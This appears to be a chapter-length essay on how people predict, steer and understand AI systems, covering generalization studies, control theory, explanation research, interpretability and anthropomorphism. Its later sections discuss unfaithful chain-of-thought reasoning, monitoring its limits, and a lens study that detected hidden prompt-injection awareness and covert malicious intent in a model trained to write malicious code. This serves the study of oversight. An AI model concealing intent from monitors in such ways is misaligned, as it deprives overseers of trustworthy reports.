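A feed is also much simpler to predict than an LLM. Every question in the experiment had the same form, with two possible answers, and a single rule determined every answer. An LLM accepts any request a person can type, and no single concept covers everything it does. The theory could still apply to one request at a time, such as asking an LLM which posts are about politics. But a person deciding whether to give an LLM a new job usually wants to know whether it will do the job correctly, and the theory would have to be extended to cover that.

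### Guessing what a language model will be good at

People usually predict what an AI system can do by generalizing from what they have seen it do, as they would with a person. If a new colleague can solve university physics problems, they assume she can do fractions but conclude nothing about her knowledge of Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize in this way about LLMs. They define the human generalization function as a person's belief about whether a model will answer one question correctly, after seeing how it answered another.

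To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how an LLM had answered a different question and asked whether they wanted to revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of LLM tests, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, people seldom changed their minds, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's beliefs, and used more of these as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 judgments.

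These judgments were regular enough for BERT to predict them from the text of the questions. It predicted a change of mind more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time on average) than after a right one (32%). People seem to judge difficulty much as they would for a person. They seem to infer little about harder questions when the system gets an easy one right, but to expect worse performance on them when it gets an easy one wrong.

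People can misjudge an LLM when they generalize from its correct answers. In one case, people saw Llama-2 correctly work out a quantity in economics and became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another case, it kept track of three football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem.

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to explain why a better model can do worse in practice. The first can do all arithmetic but nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Suppose there are 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. The same user sees the second model solve some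 multivariable calculus problems, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second model is more capable, but its user may be worse off, depending on how much harm the wrong answers do.

To see if this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's expectations fitted their actual answers. They did not watch anyone choose jobs for the models. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe, and compared the estimates with the models' answers on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score for one question was

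score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the estimated belief that it will answer correctly, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. They then scaled the average so that it lay between 0 and 1. A user who weighs errors by α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1, that means a 50% chance of success, and with α = 99 it means 99%.

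GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569), and the small model Alpaca scored lowest (0.466). At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca highest (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

This difference is very small. With such a large α, the score is almost entirely the average doubt that people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. People would therefore have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it was going to fail, and Alpaca about 61%. Because of the scaling, making fewer mistakes also barely improves a model's score. The imaginary example shows that a stronger model can do worse where people choose to use it, and the researchers prove that this is possible for any two imperfect models when one can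 do everything the other can. Their measurements are weak evidence that it happened with GPT-4.

All eight models are now obsolete, so the ranking is of historical interest. The way people generalize may last longer, though the researchers expect it to change as people get used to LLMs. Participants saw only one answer from an unnamed model, much less than a regular user sees.

In a later laboratory experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicted other humans' choices much more accurately than those of a generative AI system. The paper attributes this partly to self-projection, in which people expect the AI to choose as they would. It also cites Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), who found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for an LLM. Neither finding shows whether people misjudge the models of 2026 more or less than they misjudged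 GPT-4.

A single answer from an LLM is limited evidence of what it can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an LLM's success can depend on the format of the prompt or the length of the text it has to process. A failure or a success may therefore reflect how someone asked more than what the model can do. Someone who wants to use an LLM for payroll would learn more by running it several times on last year's payroll, where the right answers are known, than by watching it pass a difficult accounting exam.

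### Folk theories of chatbots

Users also have theories about what an LLM is. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, traces several of these to ideas that are true of part of the system but that people apply to the whole. "It's just autocomplete" fairly describes the first stage of training, but it is a poor guide to a product that can also search the web and use what it finds. At the other extreme, people infer from fluent writing that they are dealing with a mind. Lin calls these theories "folk" because of the kind of explanation they offer, not who holds them, and researchers hold them too.

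Some of these theories lead to practical mistakes. Lin cites user studies in which people confused generating an answer with searching for one, and misunderstood what a chatbot stores. Suppose a user corrects a chatbot's spelling of her name on Monday, and it spells the name correctly for the rest of the conversation. She may conclude that it has learned the name, but the correction is in the text of the conversation, which the network processes again for each reply. The network's weights have not changed, so the mistake may return in a new conversation on Tuesday unless the company keeps separate notes about its users.

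She could discover only some of this by trial and error. If the name is right on Tuesday, the product has stored it somewhere, but she can't learn from using the chatbot who can read the stored data or whether the company will train its next model on it.

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives an example from programming. Programmers list files in a file called .gitignore so that their version-control software ignores them. A programmer might assume that an AI agent can't read the listed files either, and so unknowingly send passwords stored in them to an outside company. The agent's work would look the same whether or not it had read the files.

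### How many responses control requires

Someone who can predict a system can avoid using it where it will fail, but controlling it also requires being able to respond to what it does. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out a basic limit on control in his *Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which covers both machines and living things. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes this limit, the law of requisite variety, as concerning the range of responses that an effective regulator must have.

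In Ashby's setting, a disturbance occurs, a regulator responds, and the two together determine the outcome. The regulator wants to keep the outcome as steady as possible. The law is

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response).

H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. For n equally likely possibilities, H is the base-2 logarithm of n, so H is one bit for two possibilities and three bits for eight.

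The law assumes that if the regulator makes the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes differ. The response and the outcome together therefore identify the disturbance. Knowing the response removes at most H(response) bits of uncertainty about the disturbance. Knowing the outcome must remove the rest, so the outcome's entropy must be at least H(disturbance) − H(response).

For example, a machine might spin a dial to a random one of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. A person who wants it at 0 can either leave it alone or give it half a turn. The spin is a disturbance with three bits of variety, and the response has at most one, so the outcome must have at least two, which means at least four possible positions. The person can reach this minimum by giving the dial half a turn only when it stops at 4, 5, 6 or 7. A half turn takes 4 to 0, 5 to 1 and so on, so the dial always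 ends up between 0 and 3. To get it to 0 every time, the person would need eight responses, one for each position.

To control the dial, a person with enough responses must also know which one to use. If the person can't see the dial and decides by tossing a coin, the dial is as likely to end up at 7 as at 0, so the response achieves nothing. The same is true of someone who chooses at random among all eight turns. The law gives the minimum variety needed for control when the regulator knows which response to use.

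LLM users can type any instruction they like, but they often don't know which wording will produce the result they want.

Under the law, the number of different responses a person needs to control a system depends on which outcomes they will accept. A stop button is a single response, yet it leads to the same outcome, a stopped machine, whatever has gone wrong. Similarly, a manager who only cares whether a report is acceptable doesn't need a different response to every possible report. Someone who wants to correct each kind of error in its own way and keep the system working needs more responses. The law therefore doesn't show that people can't control anything more complicated than they are, though it is sometimes cited for that claim.

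Ashby also identified a problem with regulators that respond only to errors, in a passage that *On Controllability of AI* quotes. Such a regulator gets its information about disturbances from the error it is meant to eliminate, so the better it works, the less information it gets, and it can never be perfect. A thermostat has this problem, since the room must cool slightly before the furnace comes on, but a half-degree drop rarely matters. A person who corrects an AI system only after seeing a mistake will let some mistakes through, and will never correct any that aren't visible.

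### What the good regulator theorem proves

A 1970 paper by Ashby and Roger Conant is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but its theorem is much weaker than that. If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", nobody could control an AI system without understanding it.

The theorem concerns a regulator that knows the exact state of a system and chooses a response to it. A good regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. According to the summary in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the simplest good regulators always respond to a given state in the same way.

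Suppose a regulator responds to the same state in two different ways, which lead to different outcomes. Its outcomes would vary less if it always chose the response that leads to the more common one. A regulator whose outcomes vary as little as possible must therefore get a single outcome from each state. If several responses would produce that outcome, the simplest such regulator always uses the same one.

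The person with the dial is a regulator of this kind. Their "model" of the dial is the rule "0 to 3, leave it; 4 to 7, half a turn". The rule contains no information about what makes the dial spin, and it gives the same response for 4 and 5. Conant and Ashby counted such a rule as a model because it maps states of the system onto responses, which is a much weaker requirement than most people have in mind when they call something a model.

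Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem doesn't establish this for every good regulator. Suppose the dial has two buttons that both produce a half turn, and the person presses whichever is closer to their hand. They control the dial as well as anyone could, but they don't have a fixed response to each state, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't apply to a regulator that can't see the system's state. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that agents with partial information and a memory violate the original assumptions, and anyone supervising an AI system is such an agent. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

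Even so, people often cite the paper's title as though it were the theorem. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the claim that every effective regulator must be a model of its system. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes an argument that infers an internal model from successful regulation, and then consciousness from the internal model. The paper rejects the second inference, noting that a thermostat regulates a room's temperature and nobody thinks it is conscious. But it accepts the first, which the theorem doesn't support in general.

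Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that applies more widely. They say that an agent regulates if there is some set of acceptable situations that it never leaves once it is in one. For a thermostat, these might be situations in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them when its sensors receive something new. The beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem applies even to a regulator that contains nothing most people would call a model. For example, a wedge that holds a door open regulates the door, and an observer could credit it with a single, unchanging belief about the door. The researchers compare this kind of interpretation to Dennett's intentional stance, since the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent.

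Neither theorem shows whether a person has to understand how an AI system works in order to control it. Both describe what must be true of a regulator that already succeeds, so experiments are needed to find out how people learn to control a system.

### Steering a machine without being told how

Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Actionable AI*, gave 22 pairs of people thirty minutes to learn to steer an AI system they knew nothing about. The system moved a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The researchers had not fully trained the system, so it had not learned where the screen ended and sometimes drove the cart off the edge. Players had to get the cart to the correct side of each gate in a series, as in a slalom.

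The two players had to do this together. Only one of them, the coach, could see the gates. The other had the controls, which moved and resized two circles on either side of the cart. The players had to talk to each other, so the researchers could hear what the players thought was going on.

Each circle pulled the cart towards it, more strongly if the circle was large or close. But when the cart jerked towards a circle, the pole tipped the other way, and the AI moved the cart back under the pole to keep it from falling. A player who made a circle bigger therefore saw the cart move away from it. Players compared the circles to wind, repelling magnets and the opposite of gravity. Repulsion is the wrong explanation, but it predicts where the cart will go. One player relied on it completely, never moving his circles and only making one larger and the other smaller. His team passed 103 gates, more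 than any other.

The researchers call such a theory an "operating" representation, as opposed to a correct one. Of the 22 players with the controls, 20 felt they could affect the cart. By the researchers' standard, 14 of the 22 teams learned to steer it towards a goal. Six of these were moderately good, averaging between one and three gates in a row. The other eight averaged more than three, and the best team averaged more than eleven. Telling half of the pairs beforehand that an AI controlled the cart made no difference, and most of those told said they forgot about it while playing.

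It is unclear how much of this success came from steering, because no comparison group left the circles alone throughout. The circles started at a medium size, which happened to keep the cart on the screen fairly well. One team left them alone at first and passed twelve gates in a row, then began adjusting them and never again passed more than three. The best team also adjusted them very little. Its circles overrode the AI's choice in only about 5% of the cart's steps, compared with about 18% for one of the weaker teams. Part of the skill was evidently finding a setting that let the AI do its job and then not interfering.

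The better teams also spent more time playing and less time with the game paused. The extra practice may have made them better, or the struggling teams may have stopped more often to discuss what was going wrong. Some of the weaker teams got stuck trying things that taught them little, such as making the circles too small to have any effect.

Players could not always apply what they had learned when conditions changed. Later levels added slopes, wind and bumps. Teams won only 4 of the 15 games that followed a move to a new level, compared with 21 of the 48 that followed other wins. Part of this drop would have happened anyway, because the new levels also had more gates.

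### Where knowing the behavior is enough

The cart game, like a thermostat, let people see the result they cared about, and mistakes did little harm. Many uses of AI systems are like this. Someone who asks an LLM for a shorter, less formal email can read the result, ask again, and gradually learn what works. She needs only a rough model of how the LLM responds to changes in her request. She can also choose which jobs to give an LLM knowing only how it behaves, provided that she has tried it on jobs of the same kind and can check the results.

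Users need to know how a system works when they care about results they can't see. A programmer can't learn from practice with a coding agent that it has been reading her passwords. She would have to know what the software around the model allows it to open. The company that makes the agent can explain this in a sentence, and she doesn't need to understand the network's billions of parameters. The same is true of what a chatbot stores about its users.

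Understanding a system's inner mechanism can also help people when conditions change. Sanchez and colleagues cite earlier research in which it could improve people's performance and help them transfer their skills. The cart players in Boulard and colleagues' study might have coped better with the wind if someone had told them that the AI's task was to keep the pole upright, but the study did not test this.

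Other cases are harder because the relevant mechanism is inside the network. A regulator who suspects SmartCredit of treating some group unfairly can learn a lot by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one detail and comparing the scores. If the scores differ, the bank can retrain the network and the regulator can run the test again. But the test covers only the details that someone thought to vary. To rule out a penalty for something nobody has tested, such as following French film, the regulator would have to know what the network responds to, and the bank doesn't know that either.

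## What explanations and knowledge of a model's internals add

The bank could still need to know more about SmartCredit, even though it already has every number in it. An engineer can check any step of the network's calculation on paper, and she can run the network to find out exactly how it will score an applicant.

Running the network gives the regulator one applicant's score, but she wants to know about all applicants, including people who haven't applied yet. If SmartCredit used just 40 yes-or-no facts about each person, there would be over a trillion possible applicants, and it uses far more data than that. To predict its behavior in general, people need a description much shorter than the network, such as "late payments lower the score, whatever else is true". The weights determine whether that sentence is true, but no single weight corresponds to it. The sentence and the network's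 arithmetic can both describe the network accurately.

Researchers look for such descriptions in two ways. In explainable AI, they produce explanations for users, often by varying a system's inputs and recording how its outputs change. In interpretability research, they study the numbers inside a network to find out what those numbers represent.

### Adding up the reasons for one decision

Suppose the bank told Lucie that SmartCredit's average score is 600, that her income added 40 points, and that her late card payments took off 70 and the French film fans another 20. That makes 550. This is an additive local explanation. It is local because it covers one decision, and additive because the contributions sum to the output:

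f(x) = φ0 + Σφi

Here x is the applicant's data, f(x) is the score, φ0 is a base value (usually the average score), and φi is the contribution of input i.

If Lucie has never paid a card bill late, she now knows what to dispute. But the 50-point gap between her score and the average can be divided among the inputs in many ways. A popular program called SHAP uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, and measures how much the expected output changes at each step. An input's contribution is the average change it makes across all possible orders.

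These contributions can mislead people when inputs interact. For example, a lender's program might take only two inputs, whether an applicant is self-employed and whether they live in the country. It outputs 1 (risky) if exactly one of these is true and 0 (safe) otherwise, a rule called exclusive-or. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 0.5.

Sam is self-employed and lives in a city, so he scores 1. Revealing first that he is self-employed leaves the expected output at 0.5, because half of self-employed applicants score 1 and half score 0. Revealing that he lives in a city then raises it to 1. In the other order, living in a city adds nothing and self-employment adds 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, each fact gets +0.25, and 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. Ruth is also self-employed but lives in the country, so she scores 0, and the same method gives each fact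 about her −0.25.

| Self-employed | Lives in the country | Output | Contribution of each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | +0.25 |
| No | Yes | 1 | +0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | −0.25 |
| No | No | 0 | −0.25 |

A loan officer who had seen explanations only for the applicants in the first two rows would conclude that being self-employed adds 0.25 to the risk and that living in the country adds another 0.25. For Ruth, she would predict 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, the highest possible risk, when the program's output is 0. Both explanations were correct, but she treated the contribution of self-employment as fixed, when SHAP calculates it separately for each applicant. Averaging over all four kinds of applicant would not help her, because the contributions of self-employment would cancel out and it would seem not to matter.

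If a program only adds up points for each fact, the same fact contributes the same amount for every applicant. The officer can't tell from Sam's explanation whether her program works this way.

### Testing people who have read the explanations

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP explanations give people without technical training an illusion of explanatory depth. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where a table showed 16 loan requests and an AI system's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The system combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each request. Shading showed whether each fact raised (red) or lowered (blue) the estimate from a base value of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. Participants could also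 call up new requests, or invent a borrower and see the estimate.

Forty people took part in the study over moderated video calls, and 107 worked alone online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the facts, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew how much each value mattered and how the facts interacted. After exploring the explanations, they described in 50 to 100 words how the system worked. They then answered eight questions about its estimates for new borrowers, and finally saw how they had done.

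| When participants rated their understanding | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel they understood the system better, but by the end their average rating was lower than before they had seen any. They got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right, and the moderated group got 2.85. Guessing would have produced 1.86.

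People in the moderated group lost confidence when they tried to describe the system, as in the original experiments on zippers and can openers. Part of that drop might come from rating the same thing twice, the problem Meyers and colleagues identified. The online participants hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results. They had spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten in the moderated group, and may not have thought hard enough to notice what they were missing. Anyone might lower their rating after learning they got five of eight questions wrong, so the online result is better evidence of overconfidence than of the illusion Rozenblit and Keil described.

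The study doesn't show whether the explanations helped people predict the estimates, because everyone who took the test had seen them. Six participants thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of how people go wrong. One decided that credit history affected the estimate independently of everything else, then found a borrower who didn't fit. Others remembered exceptions as short rules, like "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another fact, such as gender, also mattered. Some judged the AI system illogical when an effect went against what they expected.

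People also read too much into other kinds of explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people entirely accurate explanations of simple models. They asked participants to judge one statement that the explanation supported and one that went beyond it. Participants were most likely to over-interpret the explanations they understood best, including lists of how much each input matters. Those who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognized its limits.

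### Better predictions or more confidence

To test whether explanations help people predict a system, researchers have to compare predictions made with and without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) did this with 28 volunteers and the LLM GPT-4. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. In one phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

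With the explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Accuracy rose by six percentage points on follow-up questions that the researchers had made by adding background facts to the original question, but fell by two points on follow-ups that GPT-3.5 had written. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve" people's accuracy is too strong for such a small and uneven gain. The study was also small, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

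LLMs given the same prediction task gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Researchers often use LLMs as cheap substitutes for human participants, but here the LLM's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps an LLM may not help people.

Participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a general criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. One participant read that some programs provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer when asked whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. An explanation could also mislead people with a detail that sounded relevant. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would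 judge police officers to be in danger.

Some experiments measure only how well people think they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated both their understanding and their trust higher when they saw an LLM's written explanation alongside a visual one than when they saw the visual one alone. Chromik and colleagues' online participants also rated their understanding higher after seeing explanations, but then did badly on the test, so such ratings are poor evidence that an explanation works.

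The evidence is better for explanations that describe what would have changed the outcome. Lucie might learn that SmartCredit would have given her a passing score if her income had been €42,000. She might instead get a range, such as any income between €42,000 and €60,000. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that ranges significantly improved people's understanding of a model compared with no explanation, while single values did not. A range covers many possible applicants, so Lucie has less to guess. But the type of explanation did not significantly affect how well participants could later imitate the AI system, which suggests that they carried over little of what they had learned.

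Reviews of this research find the same mixed results. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites many studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, including one in which people got better at judging whether stock price predictions were correct, but also later work in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and performance. It also describes a small study in which the three things that improved people's mental models of an AI system were all changes to the system itself: removing irrelevant inputs, making its errors less random, and simplifying the boundary between its decisions. A bank that wants loan officers to understand its scores might therefore do better to buy a simpler model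 than to explain a complicated one.

### An LLM's written reasoning

Many LLMs write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and most will explain an answer afterwards if asked. Either kind of explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer.

Reasoning that an LLM writes before its answer can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the text that the LLM continues. For example, if an LLM writes "7 × 8 = 56" while calculating a total, it can use the 56. An explanation written after the answer can't have affected it. Even reasoning written beforehand may omit something that influenced the answer, or include steps that made no difference.

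There is good reason to doubt that these texts are generally faithful. Hong and Roth cite earlier research in which researchers could alter the reasons an LLM gave without changing its answers, which suggests that the answers didn't depend on those reasons. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention a 2025 study in which an LLM's account of how it added numbers had little to do with the method it had used. They note that people also invent explanations for their own behavior. The LLM's account of addition was clearly unfaithful, but it doesn't show how often the stated reasoning behind a long piece of work is unfaithful.

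Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, contributed to the same commentary and considers written reasoning very useful for monitoring current models. A network can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce the next word. To solve a hard problem, it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a person reading the text will see some of the work. Nanda expects this kind of monitoring to become less reliable as larger models manage more steps without writing anything.

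Users may find faithful reasoning less helpful than other explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an LLM's answers were correct. They rated its reasoning as helpful in 56.5% of responses, the lowest figure for any type of explanation. They gave the highest ratings to explanations produced independently of how the LLM had reached its answer. The more convincing people found a type of explanation, the worse they were at spotting wrong answers. Unhelpful reasoning made them more suspicious, which improved their judgments because most of the answers that came with it were wrong. If most had been right, the same suspicion would have led people to reject correct answers.

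Users don't always need an LLM's reasoning to be faithful. A programmer who reads an LLM's argument that a payroll formula is correct can check each step herself. If the argument is valid, it doesn't matter whether the LLM arrived at the formula that way. She needs the argument to be faithful if she wants to predict what the LLM will do next time, or to know whether something it left out influenced its answer.

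### Reading words from the middle of a network

Interpretability researchers try to find out what influenced a model's answer without relying on what the model writes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched several of Anthropic's Claude models for internal states that correspond to words a model could say but may never write.

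An LLM keeps a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word in a text, and each layer of the network updates that list. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a score for every possible next word. Applying this calculation directly to the middle layers works less well, because the numbers there can represent the same things differently.

The researchers therefore measured how a tiny change to each number in a middle layer would affect each number in the final layer, both at the same point in the text and later on. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged these tables over a thousand texts to pick out what a pattern of numbers generally inclines the model to say, whatever the particular text. They call the resulting tool the Jacobian lens:

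lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here h is the list of numbers from a middle layer, and J is the averaged table, which translates h into the form used in the final layer. The function norm rescales the result, W is the model's usual calculation for scoring words, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The researchers can then rank the words by these numbers.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At the word "crookedly", the lens produced "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither number.

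A list of suggestive words could be a coincidence, so the researchers also changed the numbers inside the model. When they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. They replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". In similar trials across 14 categories, the swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

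The lens captures only a small part of what happens in the network. The patterns it picks out never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still continued the passage in Spanish. The swap evidently left other information about the language intact. Information may therefore affect what the model does even when the corresponding word is missing from the lens.

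Some of the results are directly relevant to oversight. When a model read search results containing hidden instructions meant to hijack it, words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared in the lens even when its output didn't mention them. After researchers trained a model to write malicious code, "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens at the start of its responses, even on prompts where its visible behavior was unremarkable.

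Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless don't claim that monitoring with the lens is enough. The lens works best for ideas that have a one-word name. It can produce "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are connected, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. A harmful behavior that training has made automatic might not show up. Nanda and colleagues reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and raise false alarms, and thinks it will be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behavior than for confirming them.

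### What specialists and users can do with this

A specialist investigating why an AI agent took a strange action can use the lens to find explanations she might not have thought of from reading what the agent wrote. If "fake" keeps appearing in the lens's output, she can suppress the corresponding pattern and see whether the agent behaves differently. She might also replace the suspicious document with an ordinary one and run the agent again. To use the lens, she needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell LLMs as an online service usually don't give their customers.

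The regulator examining SmartCredit would need different tools, because SmartCredit outputs a score and has no vocabulary to translate into. Suppose the bank never collected applicants' religion, but the regulator suspects that the network has inferred it from other data. If she had a sample of people whose religion she knew, she could train a small program, called a probe, to predict applicants' religion from the numbers inside the network. If the probe predicted well, the network would contain the information but might not use it. To find out, she would have to change those numbers and see whether the scores changed. She could then test for something that applicants' forms don't mention, but she would first have to think of testing for religion.

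Specialists can over-interpret these tools too. Chromik and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model. A word like "fraud" is even easier to read than a chart, and Xuan and colleagues' results give reason to worry about that ease. An investigator may take the word to mean that the model is planning a fraud when it has only processed a document that contains one.

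Ordinary users can do very little with a network's internals. Lucie doesn't have access to SmartCredit, and a programmer can't tell from a list of words whether her payroll code handles February correctly. Users can benefit indirectly if specialists find a fault and the company fixes it. An explanation helps them directly when it includes something they can check, such as a late payment that never happened or a step in an argument that doesn't follow.

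Chromik and colleagues suggest that explanations should come with a way for users to test their understanding. Their participants described the system, predicted its estimates and then saw the results. In the moderated study, 85% agreed that this had helped them judge how well they understood the system, as did 69% in the online study. The eight questions took the online participants a little over three minutes. A bank could ask its loan officers to do the same exercise with SmartCredit before they rely on its explanations.

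## What leads people to see intentions in a machine

Most people who use an AI system never see an explanation of its output. When the system does something unexpected, they often explain it as they would explain a person's behavior, by saying that it wanted to change the subject or thought they were joking. This is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits or mental states to something that isn't human. It usually starts with a cue that people associate with minds, such as movement or speech. The cue brings to mind what they know about people, and they apply that knowledge to the machine unless they have another explanation and a reason to use it.

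### Shapes that chase each other

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. Most of the others wrote about people, often a bully who fights a smaller man and traps a frightened woman in a house.

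The shapes had no faces and made no sound, so the students must have based their stories on how the shapes moved. If one shape always turns a moment after another does, it looks like a chase. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments in which even simpler motion gave people the impression that something was alive and had a goal.

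The experiment shows how readily people describe movement in terms of intentions, which they can do without believing that the intentions are there. The students presumably didn't believe that a triangle can be a bully, and a story about a bully is much shorter than a list of every shape's position and speed.

### A program that answered with questions

Language is a stronger cue than movement, because until recently only people could hold a conversation. Freire and colleagues point out that Descartes believed the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in any situation.

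In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that could keep up a typed conversation. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, each with rules for taking the sentence apart and reassembling it. When a woman typed "my boyfriend made me come here," it changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you" and returned her statement as a question. If it found no keyword, it could use a stock phrase such as "Please go on." The role of therapist suited such a simple program because a therapist can respond to a remark about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats.

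Users of Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA began to credit it with understanding. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He was alarmed, and wrote that a short time with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." His daughter Miriam later objected that he had treated his secretary as stupid, when she may just have needed somewhere to put her feelings. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program, so they must have had some idea of its limits.

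The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than its workings justify. It may include users playing along as well as being fooled. The evidence from the 1960s is largely anecdotal, so it can't show how many users did either.

According to Freire and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever think the impression of talking to an agent quickly disappears with ELIZA but survives with an LLM. Freire and colleagues reply that a more lasting impression isn't necessarily more accurate. They call the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

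The words people use about machines may add to the impression that machines have intentions. "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes a program the subject of a verb that normally describes a person. Such verbs are hard to avoid. In the 19th century, Charles Babbage used mental terms to describe the parts of his calculating machines because they were convenient, though he meant only mechanical action.

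### Being polite to a computer

People also follow social conventions with machines. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) describes an experiment by Clifford Nass and two colleagues in which participants worked with a computer and then rated it. They gave it better ratings when it asked the questions itself than when the questions came from a computer in another room or on paper. People do the same with each other, since it is easier to criticize someone's work when someone else is asking. In another of Nass's experiments, people did more work for a computer that had helped them than for a different computer.

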